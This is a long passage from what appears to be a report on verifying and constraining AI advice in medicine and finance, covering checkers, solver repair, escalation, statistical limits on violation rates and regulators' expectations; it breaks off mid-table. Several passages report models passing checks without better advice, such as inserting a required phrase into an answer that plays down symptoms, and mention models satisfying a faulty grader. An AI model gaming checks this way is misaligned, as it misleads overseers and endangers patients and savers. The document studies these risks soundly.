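A repair request works better when it identifies the exact error. *VeriFin* (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026) describes a program that checks models' numerical answers about company accounts. The program takes the figures from the companies' official filings and the formula from a documented source, and a solver compares the result with the model's answer. The program then accepts the answer, rejects it or abstains. In tests with six models and three sets of questions, it accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it also rejected, or abstained on, many correct ones.

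Qwen3-30B recovered from 6.5% of rejected answers when the researchers simply asked it to revise them, and from 46.3% on the first attempt when they told it which figures and which calculation conflicted with its answer. A recovery counted only if the new answer passed the check and matched a separate answer key. The researchers used different groups of rejected answers for the two conditions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

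For purely numerical advice, a solver can make the repair itself. In *BiasMix-Finance*, Kukreja, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) asked three models to divide an investor's money among 16 funds, using prompts that encouraged mistakes such as betting heavily on technology. They set caps on volatility, fees and concentration. Between 48% and 86% of first drafts broke at least one cap, depending on the model and the prompting method. Asking a model to criticise its own draft reduced the rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 86% to 62% but made no difference for GPT-5 nano.

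The solver then looked for the closest portfolio that satisfied every cap. If $w_0$ is the model's draft and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of permitted portfolios, this is essentially

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w \in \mathcal{C}} \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

Suppose a draft puts 40% in one fund and 20% in each of three others, but no fund may exceed 25%. If only these four funds are available, the solver must put 25% in each. In the study, the violation rate after this step was 0% for every model.

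The size of the correction matters too. Every first draft for the most cautious investor broke a cap, and one put all the money into a single bond fund when the limit was 25%. A solver can make such a portfolio compliant, but only by replacing most of the original advice. It changes only the percentages, so the model's explanation may not match the portfolio the customer receives. Kukreja and colleagues used illustrative caps rather than ones from a regulation, and did not test whether the corrected portfolios suited real investors.

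### What fine-tuning changed

Training affects this sequence by changing $v$, the share of drafts that break a rule. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 1,920 clinical scenarios with example safety cards and tested it on three benchmarks. Without checks, its violation rate rose on all three, by 13 to 38 percentage points.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With 400 format examples added |
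|---|---|---|---|
| ClinHarm test set | 23.8% | 40.8% | 7.1% |
| PatientSafetyBench | 42.8% | 56.3% | 1.5% |
| MedAgentBench | 12.7% | 51.0% | 4.7% |

The main cause was that the model often stopped writing valid cards. The researchers report that its clinical reasoning was intact. Adding 400 examples of the correct format to the training data brought all three rates below their starting levels. With repair and escalation switched on, the rate was at most 1.7% at every stage.

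So a training run meant to make a model safer can break the format that its checks depend on, and developers should retest the format after every run. The jump to 51.0% also shows how much the definition of a violation matters, since a card with a missing bracket counts as one even if the advice to the patient is sound.

On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations, fine-tuning cut the violation rate without checks from 87% to 42%. With repair and escalation, the rate was 0.0% both before and after fine-tuning, but fine-tuning made the system much more useful by raising the share of answers it delivered from 9.8% to 64.3%. The model learned from examples rather than from a penalty, but a penalty that reduced violations in the drafts should have a similar effect.

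### Obeying the rules and giving good advice

An emergency physician reviewed 50 of the cases from the 70-billion-parameter model without knowing what the gates had decided. The gates had allowed the answers in 30 of these cases, all from a run with a reported violation rate of 0.0%. The physician rated 5 of the 30 answers as potentially harmful, 2 of them at the most serious level. The mistakes included a misread laboratory result, a missed acute neurological condition and an unsuitable drug.

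Because one reviewer checked only 30 answers, the true share of harmful answers could plausibly range from 7% to 34%, and even 7% is far above zero. The gates worked as designed, but no rule covered these mistakes. Similarly, a dose checker can't determine whether the patient's headache is harmless.

In the other 20 cases, the gates had withheld the original answer and the physician saw only the fixed message, so the review can't show whether the gates had stopped dangerous advice or sound advice with a faulty card. None of the fixed messages seemed harmful, but all lacked critical information.

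### How independent the measure is

Wu and colleagues counted violations using the same rules that the gates enforce, and with escalation the program withholds answers that fail a rule. A rate near zero therefore mostly shows that the software works as designed. The few remaining violations may come from rules that only flag an answer for review. The rates without escalation are more informative because they show how often a model can satisfy the rules by itself, but they still depend on the same 15 rules.

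Repair can also satisfy a rule without improving the advice. One rule requires that any recommendation to seek care include at least one of 14 listed phrases. A model can pass by adding one of them to an answer that otherwise plays down the symptoms.

GPT-4.1 separately graded the answers on HealthBench, using physicians' criteria. The scores were between 0.02 and 0.07 out of 1, even though the violation rate with repair and escalation was 0.0%. The researchers attribute the low scores to the small model, but whatever the cause, the two measures clearly assess different things.

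Other systems have a similar weakness, because a rewrite may raise an answer's score without improving the answer. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes a Canadian system that rewrites a failing text up to three times, and the same model-based scorer that rejected the text decides whether the new version passes. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots* describes a medical system in which two evaluator models score an answer, and the program refines or blocks it if the risk is too high.

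Comparing answers with an outside record can show whether a repair made them more accurate or only made them pass the checks. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) tested programs that decide whether a Korean company legally counts as small or medium-sized. One round of repair cut one program's failed checks from 10 out of 20 to zero, but its agreement with the companies' own disclosures rose only from 86.5% to 86.9%. Where the repair changed a decision, the disclosures supported the new decision in 215 cases and the old one in 170. The checks had encoded one reading of a disputed provision, and the repair made the program follow that reading whether or not it was right.

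### A design in which a person signs every report

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (Sigloch and Benzmüller, 2026) describes a system built for a German engineer who writes damage reports on medical devices for insurers and courts. The system starts checking before the model writes anything. For example, it calls the model to describe the damage only if it has the device's category, plus either the device's type and serial number or both a description of the damage and the party involved.

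After the model drafts a section, the program compares it with the source material. It checks that dates, numbers and identifiers match exactly, apart from formatting, and compares free-text statements by similarity of meaning. It shows any discrepancies to the engineer, who corrects them and must approve the report before use.

The researchers tested each component 100 times on texts where they had inserted false statements or removed true ones. The program detected every missing required input, 83% of false dates, numbers and identifiers, and 72% of false statements. It found only 65% of missing statements, partly because an omission leaves no text to compare.

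These figures are less impressive than Duke's 0.0%, but they come from a more independent test, because the researchers knew where the errors were. They show that even simple matching can miss about one false value in six, so the engineer's review is essential to the design. The program mainly checks whether the report agrees with its sources, so the engineer would also have to catch any wrong conclusion drawn from correct facts.

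### The burden on staff

With this system, the engineer spent half as long writing but twice as long on the final review, and a report took 30% less time overall. The comparison covered one engineer, who wrote three reports with the system and three without it, so the saving could easily be different elsewhere.

The Duke results allow a rough estimate of the work escalation creates. Suppose a service gives 10,000 answers a day and a clinician needs three minutes for each withheld one. The 70-billion-parameter model's 2% rate would mean 200 cases and ten hours of work a day. Qwen's 48.5% rate with the extra prompts would mean 4,850 cases and about 243 hours. Duke's scenarios were meant to provoke mistakes, so ordinary questions should lead to fewer escalations, but whether a clinic could afford to run the service would still depend on the model.

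A clinic can also have a professional approve every answer. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a Google system that questions patients but may not give them individual medical advice. A second model checks each message and rewrites it up to three times if it contains such advice. A physician then reviews the proposed diagnosis and plan before the patient sees them. This arrangement suits rules about who may diagnose and treat patients.

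In 60 consultations with actors, the system avoided giving individual advice 90% of the time. Reviewing a case took a physician about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study. But the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in only 6.7% of cases and made it worse in 21.7%. Their approval meant a licensed person had made the decision, which the law may require, but it did little to correct the system's diagnoses.

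Results on time saved are less encouraging for ordinary patient messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots seldom used AI drafts, nearly always had to edit them and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which found that editing a draft may take a physician longer than writing the reply from scratch. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) therefore evaluates drafts by how much text a clinician would have to delete or add, which a violation rate does not measure.

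Reviewers also miss errors. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. All but one physician sent at least one reply with an error, according to Medical Economics. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

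One reason reviewers may miss errors in escalated answers is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A clinic that relies on escalation could measure this risk by giving its reviewers practice cases with known errors.

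Too many false alarms can make checks less effective. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) note in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* that physicians override up to 95% of the alerts from older rule-based systems. In their experiment, pharmacists found 61% of prescribing errors with a language model's help and 46% without it, although the differences between the arrangements were not statistically significant. The exception was wrong dosage regimens, of which pharmacists found 43% with the model's help and 52% alone.

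## What test results can prove about future violations

After training a model with penalties or putting checks around it, developers usually test it, and they may find no violations. Users may still ask questions that were not in the test. How well the test result predicts whether the model will follow the rules in those cases depends mostly on how many cases the developers tested and how closely they resemble future questions.

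### Why training does not reach zero

Training can make a forbidden token very unlikely but not impossible, because a finite score never gives a probability of exactly zero. If one permitted token has nearly all the probability, a forbidden token has a probability of about one in 1,000 when its score is 6.9 lower, and about one in a million when its score is 13.8 lower.

A penalty widens this gap more and more slowly. Imagine that training adjusts the scores directly, by plain gradient descent on the semantic loss. If $p$ is the probability of the forbidden token and $t$ is the amount of training, then once $p$ is small

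$$\frac{dp}{dt} \approx -2p^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p(t)} \approx \frac{1}{p(0)} + 2t$$

Under plain gradient descent, reducing a forbidden token's probability from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 takes about as much training as getting it to one in 1,000. Real training is usually faster because common optimisers compensate for small gradients, but no finite number of steps brings the probability to exactly zero. Numerical rounding can turn a tiny probability into zero, but it does this to permitted and forbidden tokens alike.

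Training with a fixed penalty doesn't aim for zero violations. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a model required to give no unsafe answers may still give a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, even though nobody specified that trade-off.

### Always choosing the likeliest token

One reply is to stop sampling and always pick the most likely token. A model that gives "6 hours" a probability of 0.90 and "4 hours" 0.07 will then never write "4 hours" at that point. The same input will produce the same answer every time, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding on different hardware.

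The fixed answer can still be wrong, as with the model that gave "4 hours" a probability of 0.52. The chance element has moved from the sampling to the users, and the violation rate becomes

$$v = \sum_x P(x)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{the answer to } x \text{ breaks the rule}]$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of questions worded exactly as $x$, and the last factor is 1 if the answer breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Testing "How much paracetamol can I take for back pain?" settles the answer to those words only. A user who adds that the tablets are 650 mg has typed a different input, and a different token may come out on top.

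Fixed answers do help when a developer can test every possible input. For example, a dosing form that accepts 83 ages, seven weight bands and four tablet strengths, with yes-or-no questions about liver disease and heavy drinking, has 9,296 possible combinations, which a program can test in an afternoon. If none of the answers breaks the rule, the violation rate for that form is zero, as long as the checker is right and the model, the software and the rule stay the same. A free-text box has too many possible inputs to test this way.

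### No violations in 3,000 cases

For free text, the developer has to test a sample and work out what it says about the rest. If the true violation rate is $v$ and the test cases are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ cases is $(1-v)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$v_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model violates no rules in 3,000 test cases, the upper limit on its violation rate is about 0.1%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it were above 0.1%, the model would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of passing every case.

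| Independent cases, none with a violation | 95% upper limit | Violations this allows in a million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 259,000 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand violations in a million messages might be tolerable if they are missing disclaimers, but not if they are overdoses. Ruling out overdoses by testing alone takes millions of cases, each with a reliable verdict. This is a good reason to enforce a dose limit with constrained decoding, since a proof that the decoder is sound doesn't depend on sample size.

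The first row of the table shows why we can infer little about small groups from an overall limit. If 3,000 test cases include only ten children with kidney disease, finding no violations is compatible with a violation rate of 26% for those children.

If the test does find violations, the developer can extend the same reasoning with the Clopper–Pearson method. One violation in 3,000 cases gives an upper limit of 0.16%.

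These limits assume that the developer tests one finished model once. Suppose a team builds 20 versions, each with a true violation rate of 0.1%, and tests each on 3,000 new cases. The chance that at least one version shows no violations is 64%, so picking that version and quoting its limit would be misleading. Fixing the failures and running the same cases again is worse, because the developer has then fitted the model to the test.

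### Scenarios from the same patients

The Duke study of repair and escalation reported a violation rate of 0.0% for its largest model on 2,935 scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the upper limit on the true rate would be 0.10%. But the researchers built them from 645 patient encounters, about 4.6 each on average. Scenarios from one encounter share a patient and a medical history, so a model that makes a mistake in one may well make it in the others.

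A standard correction divides the number of scenarios by $1 + (k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of scenarios per encounter and $\rho$, from 0 to 1, measures how strongly violations cluster within an encounter. With $\rho = 0.5$, the 2,935 scenarios count as about 1,060 independent ones, and the limit rises to 0.28%. With $\rho = 1$, they count as 645, and the limit is 0.46%, or 4,600 violations per million answers. Since $\rho$ can't be estimated from a test without violations, the cautious choice is 0.46%.

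Even that figure applies only to encounters like the ones tested, which came from three hospitals. Finding no violations at three hospitals can't rule out that most other hospitals would see at least one. Rounding also matters a little, because one violation in 2,935 scenarios is 0.03%, which would also appear as 0.0%.

### Algorithms that can refuse to return a model

A developer can make such a test part of training, so that a model that fails it never reaches users. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2017) proposed a family of algorithms that work this way, called Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

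The user supplies data $D$, a measure $g$ of undesirable behaviour that is zero or less when the behaviour is acceptable, and a tolerated failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm $a$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\bigl(g(a(D)) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A typical version trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence limit on $g$. If the limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user keeps whatever was in place before.

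The probability applies to the algorithm's decision, not directly to any single answer. If 100 clinics each ran the algorithm on their own data with $\delta$ at 5%, on average at most about five would receive a model that exceeds the limit. The guarantee holds only if the data resemble the cases the model will handle later. It also covers only behaviour someone thought to measure, and Thomas and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee that undesirable behaviour will never occur.

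The insulin experiment directly compares a penalty with a test. In a detailed simulation of type 1 diabetes, an algorithm learned how much insulin a person should inject before meals. A standard method, whose reward penalised dangerously low blood sugar, often returned a treatment policy that made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian method returned a new policy only when it had enough evidence that low blood sugar would not become more common. In 200 trials it never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common, and it could improve on the original treatment with three to six months of data.

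Two hundred trials without a failure give an upper limit of 1.5% on the method's failure rate. The constraint also applied only to the average frequency of low blood sugar, so a patient on an approved policy could still have a dangerous day.

Seldonian algorithms have a practical drawback for a firm that buys its model from someone else. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can provide guarantees for the solution it returns but can't regulate one that another algorithm has already produced. A clinic could run a similar test on a vendor's model, but if the model failed, the clinic would have nothing to put in its place.

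### High-confidence training from human feedback

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian design to language models. The method takes a set of prompts, a reward model for helpfulness, a cost model for harm, a threshold for the average cost and a value of $\delta$. A multiplier enforces the threshold during training, much as in Safe RLHF, but training also adds a safety margin to the measured cost. Without the margin, the average cost would tend to end up right at the threshold, where the model could easily fail the final test.

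The final test uses $m$ prompts that the developer kept out of training. If $\bar{c}$ is the average cost of the model's answers to them and $s$ is the standard deviation, the upper limit is

$$U = \bar{c} + \frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for a large test with $\delta = 0.1$. Take a model with an average cost of −0.10, a standard deviation of 3 and a threshold of zero. With 4,000 held-out prompts, the limit is −0.04 and the model passes. With 1,000 prompts it is +0.02, and the same model fails for lack of evidence.

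The algorithm has a probability of at most $\delta$ of returning a model above the cost threshold, assuming that prompts are independent, the average cost follows a normal distribution, and users keep asking the same kinds of question. As in Safe RLHF, very safe answers can still offset harmful ones in the average.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, every candidate passed the test and none was unsafe. Thirty clean trials put an upper limit of 9.5% on the failure rate, which only just supports the guarantee of at most 10%, and the trials drew their training data from the same pool. In another experiment, the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model at five thresholds. The new method met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, but the researchers ran each setting only once.

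If a developer replaces the cost model with a checker that returns 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, the average is the violation rate, but the t-test becomes unreliable when violations are rare. With no violations in 3,000 cases, the average and standard deviation are both zero, so the formula gives an upper limit of zero instead of the correct 0.1%. Hoeffding's inequality, which the paper offers as an alternative, doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it is very cautious and would give a limit of 2.2% for the same result. The exact calculation suits a yes-or-no checker better than either method.

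### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, without changing the model, determines which of its answers to release, so it can be used with a vendor's model. It also fits well with escalation, since someone has to handle the withheld answers.

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) describes a version that needs a set of labelled calibration cases, a score for how reliable each answer seems, a target $\alpha$ for the average error among released answers, and a failure probability $\delta$. The program starts with a high score threshold and computes an upper confidence limit on the average error of the answers above it. If the limit is below the target, the program lowers the threshold and tries again. It stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. The fixed order avoids the problem of trying many thresholds and keeping the one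 that did best by chance.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error among released answers is at most $\alpha$, provided the calibration cases are independent and come from the same population as the future ones.

The number of test cases needed to certify a low violation rate depends on the formula for the upper limit. Certifying a rate of at most 1% with $\delta = 0.1$ requires about 15,000 released answers with no violations under Kotte's simplest formula, about 700 under a formula that accounts for the low variance, and 230 under the exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes.

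Kotte also shows that some targets are out of reach unless the program withholds a certain share of answers. If $\mu$ is the model's error rate before any filtering, and an error counts as 1, that share is at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers break a rule and the target is 1%. Even if a score ranks every violation below every good answer, meeting the target means removing the 41 lowest-ranked answers, which leaves 9 violations in 959. Real scores are much less accurate. When Kotte's models extracted names from text, scores based on token probabilities ranked a good answer above a bad one only slightly more than half the time. Scores based on agreement between repeated samples did so 65% to 72% of the time.

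Across six open-weight models and eight datasets, with target error rates between 5% and 20%, the best method could certify 80 of 716 setups. None of the 80 exceeded its target on the test data. Most of the others had error rates so far above the target that certifying them would have required withholding a large share of their answers. The tasks were extraction, short questions and multiple choice. Even the strictest target, 5%, is much too loose for a dose limit.

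Another approach filters an answer by splitting it into separate claims, scoring each one and deleting those that score too low. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) explains that this can bound the expected number of answers that contain a false claim, but often leaves the answer incomplete or unhelpful. It adds that having a model smooth over the gaps may introduce new false claims. Deletion could also create a violation in dosing advice. If the filter removes "but no more than eight tablets a day" from an answer that recommends two tablets every four hours, the remaining advice exceeds the limit.

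All these guarantees concern averages. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of case are generally impossible with a finite sample, but that researchers have developed weaker ones for topics or subgroups. A clinic could calibrate a separate threshold for children with kidney disease if it had enough of their cases.

### When the promise no longer holds

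The users may change while everything else stays the same. In the earlier example of a service for questions about medicines, 40% of the answers about children with kidney disease broke the dose rule, but only 1% of the questions were about these children, so the overall violation rate was about 0.5%. If a children's hospital starts sending patients to the service and such questions rise to 5% of the total, the overall rate becomes 2.1%.

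Kotte tested a similar change by calibrating a threshold on one dataset and using it to release answers on another. The error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did no better, although it helped when the data changed gradually. A stricter monitor, which withheld answers whenever it lacked evidence, stayed within the target in all 16, but it needed the correct verdict on withheld answers as well as released ones. Kotte proves that no method can guarantee staying within the target under arbitrary changes if it gets feedback only on released answers. A codified rule has an advantage here because a checker can give a verdict on every draft, including withheld ones.

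People who deliberately try to provoke a violation also fall outside the promise, because their questions are no random sample of ordinary use.

A test result applies only to the combination of parameters, prompt and sampling settings that was tested. Even fine-tuning on safety examples can increase violations, as it did in the Duke study, where the model's unchecked violation rate rose. A vendor may also replace a hosted model with a newer version. After any such change, the firm needs a new test of the same size and should keep sampling live answers. If a pharmacist reviews 100 random answers a day and the violation rate jumps to 1%, there is a 95% chance of finding at least one violation within three days.

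Test results prove less if the checker misses violations. If it misses half of them at random, 3,000 cases without a flag put the upper limit on the violation rate at 0.2% instead of 0.1%. If it always misses overdoses that involve a cold remedy, a clean test provides no evidence about them, however many cases it includes. The developer can test the checker on known violations, but even if it catches all of 50, its miss rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and that limit holds only if those 50 resemble the violations the model would produce.

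### The cash ISA limit

Finally, the rule itself may change, or fail to change as planned. For example, the government's *ISA reform 2027 anti circumvention rules factsheet* gives a £12,000 cash ISA limit for savers under 65 from April 2027. HMRC, the UK tax authority, had also told the industry in its *Tax free savings newsletter 19 November 2025* (2025) that the change would go ahead.

In the Autumn Budget of 2026, the Chancellor cancelled the cut from £20,000, along with a planned 22% charge on interest from cash held in a stocks and shares ISA, as Megan Thomas reports in *Stocks and shares Isa cash interest tax cancelled in Autumn Budget 2026*. Savers can still transfer money from stocks and shares ISAs to cash ISAs. According to Financial News' *HMRC drops under-65 cash Isa cut* (2026), the limit for under-65s stays at £20,000, and the government will revoke the regulations that would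 have lowered it.

A language model learns such a figure from its training data, which ends at some date. A model whose data ended before the government announced the cut would give £20,000 for May 2027, which is correct only because the cut was later cancelled. One whose data ended in the summer of 2026 could have learned £12,000 from official pages. Even for a model trained after the Budget, the training data will include a year of articles about the lower limit and only a few weeks of articles about its cancellation. Web search can help, but it may return the old factsheet as well as the news.

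Fine-tuning can entrench a wrong figure. Suppose a developer prepared for April 2027 by penalising any answer that let a 40-year-old pay more than £12,000 into a cash ISA. The penalty would now push the model away from correct advice, and a saver who followed its answer could leave £8,000 of the cash allowance unused. If the government had cut the allowance to £12,000 and the developer had done nothing, the model would have led savers to pay in too much.

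As with FINRA's new exception, the developer would have to retrain the model and repeat the tests. Even if the limit is stored in a separate program, someone has to hear about the Budget and delete the entry for 2027. The test cases need the same correction, because the outdated model would pass 3,000 cases marked against the £12,000 limit and the correct model would fail them.

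## What regulators ask firms to show

A firm that gives medical or financial advice may also have to convince a regulator that its answers comply. Regulators mostly ask how the system behaves in use, and they look for test results, logs of answers, reviews by qualified people and a named person who is responsible. None of the authorities below prescribes a training method or accepts one as proof of compliance. A training penalty may help a firm get good results, but the firm still has to show them to the regulator.

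### Broker-dealers in the United States

FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report*, published in December 2025, has a new chapter on generative AI. FINRA intends its rules to be "technologically neutral", so they cover a message written by a model just as they cover one written by an employee. If a firm's chatbot promises a retail customer an 8% return, the firm is as responsible under Rule 2210 as if a broker had made the promise, regardless of how the developer trained the model.

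Another FINRA rule, 3110, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. If a firm uses a model in that system, for example to screen outgoing messages, FINRA suggests that the firm consider the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy in its policies.

FINRA also suggests that firms test a model's privacy, integrity, reliability and accuracy, then keep monitoring its prompts and answers. Firms could store logs, record which version of the model they used and when, and have people review samples for errors and bias. If a customer complains in June about an answer from January, the firm can then find the answer in its logs and use the version record to check whether it tested the version that produced it, and what the results were.

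FINRA states that the report creates no new legal requirements and that firms should not treat its examples as mandatory. Existing rules remain binding, so a firm could follow every suggestion in the report and still break Rule 2210.

In the chapter, FINRA mentions rewards in training as a risk, warning that "misaligned or poorly designed reward functions" could lead an AI agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets. The experiments in which models learned to satisfy a faulty grader support that warning. A firm that tells an examiner it rewarded compliance should therefore expect questions about what the reward measured.

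Many firms buy their models and can't see how the vendor trained them. FINRA's examples of good practice for managing vendors include assessing how vendors use generative AI and keeping an inventory of their software with version numbers. A firm can do both without access to the training process.

### The Mills Review

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates the conduct of UK financial firms. Its board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, concluded that the existing rules remain sound but will be harder to apply as AI systems act more independently.

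The two most important sets of requirements here are standards rather than codified rules. The Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The Senior Managers Regime makes named individuals responsible for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in their areas.

Mills describes five stages of AI independence, from a tool to a system that acts within agreed limits while a person watches. An ISA saver might first ask a system to explain the allowance, then to recommend an account. Later the system might prepare a transfer for the saver to approve, and eventually move money by itself whenever it found a better rate. Mills expects the rules to work well while the saver still makes the decision. Once the system decides, the firm will find it harder to show that the saver understood and consented to what it did, because one agreement at the start may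 not cover thousands of small decisions.

The review recommends that the FCA expect firms to demonstrate more. Firms would monitor how their systems behave, keep testing them after launch, detect when they move outside expected bounds, and have a process for responding. Mills notes that checking a model once does not always address the problems of current AI, such as changes in its behaviour over time. On this view, passing 3,000 test cases before launch would be useful evidence but not enough. A program that blocks ISA payments above the allowance and logs each attempt would provide some of the further evidence needed.

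Firms told the review they wanted clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable steps. A senior manager could plausibly list penalty training as one such step. But Mills's list of evidence concerns outcomes and controls, so the manager would still have to show what the training achieved.

A firm probably won't be able to rely on official certification of a model. Mills recommends that the FCA's AI Lab learn to assess models instead of depending only on what firms and developers report, but "without becoming a certification function".

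### Chatbots outside the FCA's remit

The FCA can demand evidence only from firms within its remit, which depends on what they do. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, general-purpose chatbots are outside the remit, while tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably be inside it. A wrong answer about an ISA could therefore fall within the FCA's remit if it came from a bank's advice tool, but not if it came from ChatGPT.

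In an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who held or were considering investments, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated, according to EconoTimes. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% correctly said that they would have no formal route to redress after getting investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

In a speech on 19 October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). The FCA set no deadline. Providers that agree could display the disclaimer in their own software, as a clinic can to comply with AB 3030.

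On the same day, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice for firms that it does regulate. Like FINRA's suggestions, these add no requirements. One example covers testing results across different groups of customers, which could reveal a problem that doesn't show in the overall violation rate. EconoTimes adds that firms remain responsible for AI services they buy from others, so a bank can't blame its vendor for a bad answer. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that want to offer AI agents in financial services.

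The solicitor Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion about general-purpose AI "deserves serious scrutiny". Regulated firms also complain that a chatbot can tailor its answer to one person without meeting the obligations that apply when they make recommendations to groups of similar customers under a scheme called targeted support.

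Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general-purpose models within three to six months, or by early January 2027. He also suggested that it consider asking the government for more powers in the longer term. In October, however, the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out campaigning for new legislation on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). For now, the companies behind the most widely used chatbots do not have to give the FCA evidence that the chatbots' financial answers follow the rules.

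### Medical software in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Federal law excludes from that category some clinical decision support software, which helps professionals prevent, diagnose or treat disease. To be excluded, a program must meet several conditions. Among them, it must not analyse medical images, and it must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the program. FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets these conditions.

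A dose checker might be excluded from the FDA's definition of a device if it shows a pharmacist the drug's strength, the dosing interval, the patient's dose limit and the calculation behind its warning. A chatbot that gives patients dosing advice can't use this exclusion, which covers only software that supports health professionals. Whether the FDA treats the chatbot as a device depends largely on its intended use.

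The exclusion does not depend on how the developer trained the model. But ordinary code or a solver is more practical when a professional has to review the reasoning, because a training penalty leaves no readable limit for a pharmacist to inspect.

If the software counts as a medical device, its maker can ask the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes, including retraining. The plan must explain how the maker will test those changes.

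### Utah's rules for renewing prescriptions

Utah regulators and Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service, have set detailed written conditions for an AI system that makes a medical decision. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of existing prescriptions for Utah residents. The parties signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension.

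The state's licensing division promises not to enforce certain licensing rules against Doctronic for these renewals, as long as the company follows the agreement. A patient who is harmed can still sue.

Software can enforce several of the conditions without relying on the model's judgement:

- The drug must be on a fixed list of 192, which includes common treatments for blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The pilot excludes controlled substances.
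- A licensed provider must have prescribed the drug before. The system may renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days but may not start a drug or change the treatment.
- Before using the service, the patient must acknowledge a notice that gives the company's contact details, states that the patient is dealing with AI, and explains how the company uses data and how to complain to the state.
- If prescription records show a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case must go to a provider licensed in Utah.

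Suppose a patient uploads a photo of a bottle of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list, labelled 10 mg once a day. The system matches the name on the label to the patient's verified identity and checks the patient's prescription records through the Surescripts network. If a doctor raised the dose to 20 mg last month, the system must not renew the old dose. A program can compare the two doses reliably if the record is complete and the system has read the label correctly.

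The rest of the decision is harder to write as rules. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, then decides whether renewal is clinically appropriate. That decision depends on the patient's answers as well as the model's judgement. The AI must refer cases that are complex or show signs of complications to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also request a physician's review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) examined whether the pilot should require access to health records from patients' usual providers, and compared that with the information clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions.

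### Three phases of physician review

The agreement reduces physician review in stages. The table's last column applies the earlier calculation for a clean test, assuming cases are independent and reviewers miss nothing.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | 95% upper limit if reviewers find no serious error |
|---|---|---|---|
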